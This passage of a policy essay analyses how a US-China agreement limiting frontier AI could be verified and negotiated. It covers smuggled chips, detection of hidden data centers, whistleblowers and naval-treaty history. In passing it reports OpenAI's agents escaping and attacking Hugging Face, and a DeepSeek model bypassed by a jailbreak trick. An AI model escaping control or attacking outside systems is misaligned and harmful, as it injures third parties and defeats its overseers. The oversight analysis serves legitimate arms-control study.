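The Chinese part of the inventory is especially uncertain because so many chips arrived illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip may count as more than one.) The median would be about a third of China's total.

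Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. It lowers that number to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each sells, which gives 700,000.

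The rough agreement is reassuring, but both methods involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI assumes that investigators notice between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, and says the evidence doesn't show where in that range the true share lies. Earlier estimates don't add much independent support. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and a ChinaTalk analyst later estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The ChinaTalk figure builds on the think tank's, and Epoch AI's grey-market method borrows from it too.

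In the largest smuggling case, American prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers and using faked documents and dummy equipment to get through audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. If the accusations are true, inspectors would have to test the hardware as well as count it.

Suppose China joined an agreement and had to declare all its chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that it has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. With smuggled chips included, American officials would expect a total between 1.5 and 2.8 million. A declaration of 1.9 million would therefore seem plausible, but it would leave out 900,000 if the true total were 2.8 million.

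Persuading owners to declare smuggled chips may be easier than finding the chips, since selling them is legal inside China. Owners would be more willing to come forward if Washington promised not to punish them.

An inventory would also need to cover Chinese production. Huawei's output is small beside Nvidia's, but the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that it could reach two million chips in 2026 under very aggressive assumptions. Epoch AI can estimate Nvidia's shipments from the company's revenue, but it relies on outside analysts for Huawei's. Chipmaking machines also reach China illegally. Fortune (2026) reported that Applied Materials received a $252 million penalty for shipping $126 million worth there.

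### What satellites and electricity records can show

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so analysts look for cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's site descriptions with the time each site would need to reach two possible caps, again assuming that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The lower cap is from MIRI's proposal, and the higher one, 10²⁷ operations, is from two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed.

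| H100-equivalents | What is visible from above | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large industrial site | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant on an oddly small building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 317 years |

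Satellites are therefore suited to enforcing a high cap. A site too small for them to recognize would take decades to reach 10²⁷ alone, though several working together would take less time. Satellites are nearly useless for enforcing MIRI's cap, because a single container could reach it in four months.

The evidence for this dividing line is thin. It comes from one study, in which an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts (the power that 10,000 H100s use) in the sample and missed all four below. Nobody was trying to hide these data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if people did try, nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

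Satellite images are better for following a data center's construction than for finding one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In one of its two case studies, a developer in the United Arab Emirates announced that a building's steel structures were complete when images showed they weren't. In the other, cooling equipment at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis led to an estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months to plan and build, so images might give useful early warning of a new one, but they might give no warning of a project that moved into an existing building.

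Public searches also miss a great deal. Epoch AI's database of computing clusters covered only 10–20% of the world's total in early 2025, and it covered Chinese companies particularly poorly. 404 Media reports that Epoch's researchers acknowledge sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing. Intelligence agencies presumably find more, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

Electricity records could reveal a large load that runs steadily day and night. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at roughly 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. A cluster of a hundred H100s would be harder to spot, because it uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also run around the clock, so a suspicious load would justify a visit but wouldn't prove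 cheating. The inspecting country would also need the host's utilities to hand over their records, whereas satellite imaging requires no permission. Baker and colleagues suggest also checking the records of companies that supply data centers with specialized components.

### People who know about the project

Aaron Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft, expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence to be the most effective ways to find covert projects (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026). He suggests rewarding whistleblowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would probably matter more to a scientist in an authoritarian country.

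Agencies can also intercept messages, recruit informants and follow payments for chips or staff. These sources can reveal what a building is for, which photographs cannot. But informants may lie or misunderstand what they saw, and a government may expose them by publishing their evidence.

Inspectors could interview researchers and officials too. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to question staff. It also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. The other member cannot refuse, but no country has ever demanded such an inspection.

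The chance of a leak rises with the number of people involved. If each insider had a 0.1% chance a year of exposing the project (an invented figure), a project with 1,000 people would have a 63% chance of exposure within a year. One with 50 people, perhaps because AI did most of the research, would have a 5% chance.

Nuclear history offers some encouragement that hidden programs can be found. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) lists four secret nuclear efforts that other countries have uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that the strongest inspection systems have had no known major failures, though weaker, earlier systems have. But neither record can include undetected cheating, and North Korea built a bomb even though its effort was uncovered.

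### Combining three weak sources

Suppose satellites, financial intelligence and informants each have a 30% chance a year of exposing a secret project. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it in a year is 0.7³, or about 34%, so at least one has about a 66% chance of finding it. That is more than the 50% needed to deter cheating in the starting case of the earlier compliance example.

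In practice, the sources tend to miss the same projects, because a government that hides its buildings well probably also hides its payments and chooses its staff carefully. Suppose half of all secret projects are careless, and each source has a 55% chance of finding any one of them. The other half are disciplined, and each source has only a 5% chance. The average for each source is still 30%, but the three together would find 91% of the careless projects and 14% of the disciplined ones, or 53% overall. A government that risked a breakout would presumably try to run a disciplined project.

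A hidden project also has to be exposed early. A 66% chance of exposure over a year is about 8.5% a month. If the project needs twelve months and the other country needs three months to respond, there is a 55% chance that somebody finds it in time, within the first nine months. If the project needs only six months, the chance falls to 23%. The time available would shrink during a long pause, as Gan's model shows. After training finishes, the host can copy the weights elsewhere, and closing the data center no longer removes the model. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) says that a system that detects a run only at that point provides information rather than a warning.

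### Why research is harder to observe than computing

The MIRI draft also restricts research, but many of the better training methods it aims to prevent need little hardware to discover. Scher cites a study of the improvements behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these improvements with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations in total. Both figures are below the levels at which the draft would require monitoring or approval, so a laboratory could have made those discoveries while obeying the draft's limits on chips and training. Scher knows of no reliable way to find all clusters that small.

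Some features of AI research help inspectors. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and some important ones help much less at small scale, so a secret laboratory would eventually want a bigger cluster. Also, few people can advance the frontier. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate, although the number could range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is included.

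The law would deter many researchers. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would reduce effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, one year's progress would take ten years at 10% of the former effort. Progress would probably slow by less than that, since the remaining researchers would try the most promising ideas first.

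Automating AI research makes forbidden research both easier and harder to find. Inspectors could read everything an AI researcher writes, with fewer legal and moral objections than if the researcher were a person. But anyone with the weights can copy an AI researcher, and once AI can do the whole job, a secret project needs only chips. Inspectors would then have to search for hidden computing again, but at much smaller sites.

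### What monitoring research would cost

Scher lists 28 possible measures. Some are the methods described above for finding covert projects, and others would apply to companies and researchers who declare themselves. The last column is a judgement about the cost.

| Measure | What it could catch or prevent | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|
| AI review of all code at high-risk organizations | New training methods | A machine reads everyone's work, though inspectors might see only the findings |
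| Permanent outside auditors | Forbidden projects inside a known company | Less confidentiality |
| Monitoring software, perhaps with secure offices | Forbidden work by employees | Constant surveillance at work |
| Approval of research plans and review before publication | Mostly accidental violations | Delay, and officials who can block an idea or a result |
| Review of training code on monitored clusters | Use of secretly developed methods | Companies must reveal their methods to a reviewer |
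| Monitoring what people ask AI models to do | Automated research | Software reads users' prompts and the answers |
| Limits on AI's research skills, such as training on at most 5% code | Automated research | Probably worse coding assistants for everyone |

Reviewing training code seems the most worthwhile measure. It could stop a secret laboratory from using the large monitored clusters to apply its discoveries, though it can't find the laboratory. Requiring approval of research plans seems the least worthwhile. As Scher acknowledges, it is hard to predict what research will lead to, and a nervous official would have strong reason to refuse.

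Under the Atomic Energy Act, the United States already treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret by default, even if a private citizen came up with it. But nuclear weapon designs have few civilian uses, while a better way to train a model might help a hospital as much as a weapons laboratory. Scher warns that governments could misuse these measures for political repression or suppress legitimate research. He doesn't say which research should be illegal, and the effects of a ban depend heavily on that. A ban on frontier training methods would affect perhaps tens of thousands of people, while a ban on machine learning research in general would affect much of computer science.

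### The test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave each side a chance to spy. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the two countries signed that summer, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

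The United States had been working on detection since 1959 under Project Vela, which funded seismic research and satellites that could detect nuclear explosions in space. The country launched the first two satellites in October 1963, days after the treaty took effect. Later, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods for monitoring a complete ban. The system that grew out of this work has about 300 sensor stations.

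The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its program, hiding much of the work in a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989.

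Biopreparat's history is discouraging for anyone relying on whistleblowers. If it had about 30,000 employees and fifteen years passed before the first important defection, there was one such defection per 450,000 years of employment. At that rate, a project with 1,000 people would have a 0.2% chance of being exposed in a year, far below the 63% in the invented example. Most Biopreparat employees knew little about the wider program and couldn't easily leave the country, so the true rate for informed insiders was higher. But a secret AI project could keep its staff just as isolated.

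Large training runs are closer to the nuclear case, and algorithm research is closer to the biological one. Missile silos are large and easy to identify, while the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley also places frontier computing between the nuclear and biological cases. A big cluster is as hard to hide as a silo but, like a fermenter, has many possible uses.

Neither comparison is exact. A nuclear explosion produces a signal that few other things resemble, while a training run looks much like other computing. The computing needed for a given capability also keeps falling, whereas the signal from a bomb of a given size doesn't shrink every year. On the other hand, a frontier run can last for months, so inspectors might stop it before it finishes. AI developers also depend on chips from a handful of factories, and biologists have no comparable bottleneck.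 The biggest difference is that a successful cheat could immediately use a secret model to start building a better one, whereas the Soviet Union could do little with its secret biological weapons short of starting a war.

For AI, the 1963 approach would mean limiting large training runs now and leaving small-scale research legal until somebody can verify a ban on it. That research would gradually make the compute cap less effective, much as underground tests let both superpowers keep developing weapons for almost thirty years. This still seems better than a research ban that nobody can verify, which would probably restrain American scientists more than Chinese ones because secrets tend to leak in the United States.

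### Is an agreement with China unverifiable?

The Dossier is right about research. Nobody today could rule out that someone in China is testing a better algorithm on eight chips, and the full MIRI draft depends on rules against such research.

Large training runs need buildings, power and chips that outsiders can look for, even in a secretive country. China is secretive about its nuclear forces too, yet an outside analyst publicly identified a missile silo field near Hami in July 2021, as Carnegie Corporation of New York describes. Quartz reported on Chinese plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in some three dozen desert data centers, and those plans came to light without any treaty or inspectors. China might refuse to admit inspectors, in which case the United States shouldn't sign, but an authoritarian government can let them in. China already belongs to the Chemical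 Weapons Convention, which has rules on inspections and interviews.

The word "unverifiable" also obscures the value of imperfect detection. Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban treated imperfect detection as worthless because of cavity decoupling, in which a country muffles a test by setting it off in a large underground cave. This was possible but difficult, and Daley points out that science alone couldn't settle how much of that risk to accept. Satellites, chip records and inspections together might detect enough to deter cheating on a high cap, but a low cap with a research ban needs far more detection than anyone can offer today.

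China would have the same problem finding hidden chips in the United States, but on a larger scale. If the United States has 75% of the world's AI chips, 1% of its stock would be about 150,000 chips, or roughly a twelfth of China's total. Chinese negotiators would want at least as much help finding hidden chips in the United States as American negotiators want in China.

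## Finding terms Washington and Beijing could accept

The two governments must want the same agreement before inspectors can check it. American officials say they want to stay ahead in AI, and Chinese officials say they want to develop it on equal terms. Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on frontier models, so negotiators would have to offer each side something else it wants or ease one of its fears.

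### What each government says it wants

President Trump told Fox News in November that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes him saying that "whoever wins SI wins". (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.) At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that month, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He would probably be inclined to oppose a treaty run by an international authority, but he might be more open to a bilateral deal that he had negotiated himself.

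Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, says the United States "must stay ahead". He told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that frontier American laboratories are the best defense against them. The claim about Chinese models is wrong, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But an official who holds that belief will see a pause as giving up a defense while the attacks continue.

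Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI across the economy. The "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet, aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Under a cap on new frontier models, China could still pursue these targets with the models it already has. American chip controls are a more direct obstacle, because every factory or hospital that uses AI needs computing power to run it.

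China also wants a say in the rules. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes technological monopolies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. A two-country freeze designed to keep one country ahead would contradict these positions.

Chinese state media have charged that the American slowdown plan would preserve American dominance. Amodei has made that charge easy to believe by proposing, in the same essay, an understanding with China and restrictions on its access to chips.

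Chinese experts repeated the objection to slowing down at a forum in Hong Kong in early December, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said development matters most. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and markets should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with interests at stake. He would treat AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports.

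But Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or change their goals on their own. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the forum, said recursive self-improvement had already begun. Both men advise the government but don't speak for it. Still, Gao's exception could cover some of what Amodei fears most, so a narrow rule about self-improving systems may have a better chance in Beijing than anything called a slowdown.

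### From the September dialogue to the Shenzhen summit

The two governments held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month and agreed to continue the dialogue, with another exchange by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

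The channel is meant for cases like the Hugging Face attack, but with a victim in the other country. If escaped American agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for notifying each other, and technical staff to handle the notifications. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

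Officials can't use a hotline to report an escaped AI system until the company responsible for it notices the escape. OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack only six days after it ended. If the victim had been Chinese, American officials would have had nothing to report to Beijing until then.

Bessent said on November 10 that the United States and China would share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed possible Chinese aims for the November dialogue in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, including common grades of risk, deadlines for reporting incidents, consequences for failing to report them, and a voice for more countries. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed the dialogue for November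 27. Public reports from early December don't establish whether it took place.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safety guardrails, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails." Only Bessent described a specific one. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement included this. The Chinese account says that AI should stay under human control but doesn't mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Nobody has said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The new understanding is broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should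 control the use of nuclear weapons, but it is just as hard to verify.

On the day of the meeting, a new American rule took effect that further restricted China's access to advanced chips. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes a Taiwanese political scientist, Kuo Yu-jen, who thinks Xi aimed to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". The two leaders expect to meet again at the Group of 20 (G20) summit near Miami on December 14 and 15, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). New technologies are among the summit's themes, but analysts expect the leaders' meeting to bring stability and little progress.

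Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. Chan similarly calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. They are probably right about current relations, but a frightening enough incident could change them. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

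### Equal limits and the naval treaty of 1922

Negotiators would have to decide whether to make the limits equal or to preserve the American lead. A shared cap on capability would let China catch up, whereas a shared limit on the rate of progress would keep the gap where it is. Negotiators could also set a ratio between the two countries' computing power, as five countries once did for their navies.

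In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, those countries capped the total tonnage of their capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that then decided naval power. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3.

The United States could have outbuilt them all. It had 15 capital ships under construction when the conference opened in November 1921. But the First World War was over, Congress did not want to pay for a naval race, and a larger American fleet would have given Britain and Japan a reason to build more. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, including the 15 unfinished ones. In return, the United States got equality with Britain and saved a lot of money. A related treaty ended the alliance between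 Britain and Japan, which had worried American planners.

Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and settled for 60%. Its navy was consuming about a third of the national budget, and the head of its delegation, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, believed that Japan would lose a building race against a much richer country. Japan also received something for accepting the lower ratio. The United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Without strong bases nearby, the larger American fleet would have had trouble fighting close to Japan. (American codebreakers were also reading Tokyo's telegrams, so Hughes knew that Japan would accept 60% if he held out.)

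The limits held for about fourteen years. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, and the navies soon competed to build those instead. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruisers too, but many Japanese officers considered Japan's lower ratios a humiliation and a danger. As they and other nationalists gained power, Japan demanded equality. The other countries refused, so Japan gave notice in December 1934 and the 1922 treaty expired at the end of 1936.

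A 5:3 ratio would be unrealistic for AI chips today. If the United States has five times as much AI computing power as China, reaching 5:3 would require China to triple its stock or the United States to give up two thirds of its own. The 1922 ratio was acceptable partly because it was close to the navies' existing strength. A ratio matching current AI computing power would be 5:1, or 9:1 on Parrack's estimate, and Chinese leaders would find either much harder to defend at home than Japan's leaders found 5:3.

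The promise about Pacific bases is a more useful model. China might accept a lower limit if the United States restricted how it could use its advantage, such as by promising not to attack Chinese data centers or use AI against Chinese nuclear forces. Those promises would be harder to verify than a ban on fortifying Guam. The agreement would also need an expiry date or a schedule for narrowing the ratio, because permanent second place would give Chinese nationalists the same grievance that Japanese officers had in the 1930s.

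### Would a larger lead help?

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, describes two futures. In the first, the United States tightens chip controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, it does neither, and China is only a few months behind. Anthropic thinks the United States could engage China on safety most successfully in the first future.

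The paper gives two main reasons. In a close race, companies feel pressure to release models without adequate precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate them. A large lead would also give the United States leverage to encourage Beijing to cooperate. McGuire offers some support for this view, as he thinks China complicates talks by being close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan adds that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve discussions.

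The objection is that a country far behind would have less reason to sign, because a freeze would lock in a larger disadvantage. The model by Roussel and colleagues suggests that a follower becomes harder to persuade as the gap grows. A simple bargaining model shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose leadership in AI is worth 100 in total, and the two countries can either divide it by agreement or race for all of it. China wins the race with probability *p*, and each country loses *r* to danger and wasted effort if they race. China expects 100*p* − *r* from racing, so it will accept any agreement worth more than that. The United States expects 100(1 − *p*) − *r*, so it will concede up to 100*p* + *r* to China. The numbers below are invented.

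| Situation | China's chance of winning | Cost of racing to each | Least China would accept | Most the United States would concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race | 40% | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Large American lead | 15% | 20 | 0 | 35 |
| Large lead that also makes racing safer | 15% | 5 | 10 | 20 |

In the close race, both countries would accept an equal split. With a large lead, the United States would refuse one, but China would settle for much less. A larger lead therefore gets Washington better terms without necessarily making an agreement more likely. If Anthropic is also right that a large lead makes the race safer, the last row applies, and both countries have less to gain from an agreement. Even without an agreement, the world might still be safer than in a close race because the leader would take more care.

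China's expectations about the gap matter at least as much as its current size. A government does better to wait and bargain later if it expects to catch up, and to sign early if it expects to fall further behind. Japan signed in 1922 largely because it expected to fall further behind. Anthropic's strategy could work the same way if Chinese leaders became convinced that chip controls would hold them back permanently, but so far they seem to be counting on their own chips.

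The paper also proposes nothing that China would get in return for cooperating, whereas Hughes had to offer to scrap American ships. It recommends closing loopholes in the controls, stopping distillation and exporting American AI. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these recommendations, because tighter controls would weaken its Chinese competitors whether or not they led to an agreement.

### Chip controls as leverage or payment

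Export controls are the most obvious thing the United States could trade, since they are already in force and China wants them eased, but Washington is currently tightening them. On November 16 the Commerce Department moved to restrict the computing power that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. The Treasury, which leads the AI talks, and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent treats export controls and the AI talks as separate subjects, and says that the understanding on military AI has "nothing to do with competition".

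Keeping the controls slows China whether or not it signs, but they lose some of their value as leverage if Chinese leaders believe Washington would keep them anyway. China can also retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, and that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that month. Chipmakers need some of these minerals. The wider trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, and a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI dialogue, which is part of the trade consultations.

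Easing the controls in exchange for a pause has a different problem. If the United States sold China a million advanced chips under such a deal, China could leave the agreement a year later and keep them. Selling less advanced chips would be safer, but China might offer little in return. The Nvidia H200 is already the best chip that China may buy with a license, and Bessent describes a "paucity" of Chinese orders for it in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

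Renting chips to China would suit this bargain better than selling them. The United States could let Chinese companies use advanced chips in a declared data center in a third country, where inspectors could check how the companies used them. If China broke the agreement, the operator could cut off access the same day. Chinese leaders would dislike depending on a supply that Washington could end, and would probably demand some chips of their own. But Chinese companies evidently value rented computing. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. The November rule is meant to close this route, which is also the one the United States could most safely reopen as a reward.

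The United States could also offer a share of AI's benefits as an incentive to agree. It might give China, and the poorer countries that China says it speaks for, access to its best medical and scientific models. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains a similar bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and get help with civilian nuclear technology. The danger is that technology shared for its benefits may also be useful for weapons. In 1974 India, which never joined the treaty, tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Similarly, a Chinese company with access to an American model could use its outputs to train a model of its own.

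The United States would give up less by sharing methods for testing and safeguarding models, and it would benefit if China used them. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. When CAISI's testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. People worldwide download Chinese models, so better safeguards on them would protect Americans too. The United States therefore has a good reason to share the methods even without a treaty, so China need not give much in return.

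### The countries that supply the chips

Washington and Beijing can't limit computing power without other governments, because parts of the chip supply chain are outside both countries. Anthropic credits the American lead in chips partly to companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. An agreement would need these governments to admit inspectors, share sales records and block sales to customers who had not declared their chips. The last column of the table is a judgement.

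| Place | What it provides | Why it might hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's machines for printing chips, and their maintenance | Lost sales to China |
| Taiwan | TSMC's chip factories | Fear of a deal that Washington and Beijing make at its expense |
| South Korea | Much of the memory in AI chips, from Samsung and SK Hynix | Lost sales, and Chinese pressure on Korean factories in China |
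| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and materials | Lost sales, and Chinese limits on minerals |
| Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and other hosts | Data centers that foreign companies rent | Lost investment, and inspections on their territory |

Most other countries could join later. A government without a large stock of AI chips can't train a frontier model, so its refusal would do little harm at first. But if the Netherlands refused, ASML could equip new chip factories outside the agreement, and inspectors couldn't track chips from the factories where they are made. China's wish to involve more countries is therefore more political than technical, though the United States might give up little by meeting it. APEC's members have already discussed the safe deployment of AI, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*.

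Taiwan is the hardest case. China claims it as its own territory and would not sign a treaty that treated it as a state. But the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities, even though Taiwan is not a member, under an arrangement that includes the United States. Inspectors could enter TSMC's factories on similar terms. Taiwan would still have reason to worry, because its importance to the chip supply helps protect it, and Xi raised his demands about the island again in Shenzhen.

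Nearly all the suppliers are American partners, so China would worry that they could refuse to sell it chips or maintain its machines after it had opened its data centers. China would want a guaranteed supply for permitted uses, and might insist on keeping its power to restrict minerals in case the guarantee failed.

### Who gives up what first

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for controlling them to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, inspect every country, and punish violators, and no government could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing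 ones within three months, and work out the controls afterwards.

Either order required one government to trust the other. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its chance of building a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was making any. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Moscow. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A better order might not have saved the plan, because Stalin already had a bomb program under way and objected to losing his veto.

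An AI agreement could fail over the same question of who acts first. American negotiators would want China to open its data centers to inspectors before the United States eased chip controls, while Chinese negotiators would want the chips first. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, says China has learned not to carry out its side of a deal all at once: "They'll do it step by step."

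Small, simultaneous steps reduce the risk of going first. Suppose China would open 100 data centers to inspection and the United States would let Chinese companies rent 100,000 chips. If they traded access to 10 data centers for access to 10,000 chips at a time, neither could lose more than a tenth of what it had offered before it noticed that the other had stopped. This works well for chips and seals on buildings but less well for secrets, because inspectors might learn most of what they wanted to know at the first few sites. And if each step took three months, all ten would take two and a half years, much longer than the current American lead.

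Some analysts make a sensible case for starting small. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that starting with something relatively easy can build trust, though he had farm trade in mind and named AI among the harder subjects. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. But a government that only wanted to gain time could keep taking easy steps indefinitely, which is what Kuo suspects China of doing. A full agreement would set the final goal and let negotiators trade a concession on chips for one on inspections. It would also give the two sides many more clauses to dispute while both kept developing AI.

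The two governments should probably agree on the whole sequence at the start, then carry it out in stages, with each concession tied to a matching one. Neither is close to doing that. For now, testing models before release is the most promising subject for talks because both sides have shown some interest in it. Bessent wants to exchange testing methods, Gong's comparison with aviation implies common safety standards, and the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Common tests would not slow either country down, but any later limit based on capability would need them, and the two governments could develop them without first deciding which country should be ahead.

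## Winning consent inside the United States

If American and Chinese negotiators agreed on terms, the president would have to choose the deal's form under American law. Chinese leaders would care about that choice because it determines whether the US government can make OpenAI or Google comply and how easily the next president could withdraw. Private companies train America's frontier models, so a promise that binds only the government would not stop a training run.

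### What each legal route can bind

| Route | Who has to agree | Could it stop a company's training run? | Could a later president drop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators voting | Usually only after Congress passes a law to carry it out | In practice yes, but that law would remain |
| Agreement approved by Congress | The president and a majority of both houses | Yes, if the approving law includes a ban | Perhaps the agreement, but not the law |
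| Executive agreement | The president | Only under powers that existing laws give him | Yes |
| Political commitment | The president | No | Yes, at once |
| Domestic law | Both houses and the president, or two thirds of both houses over his veto | Yes | No, though he could enforce it weakly |

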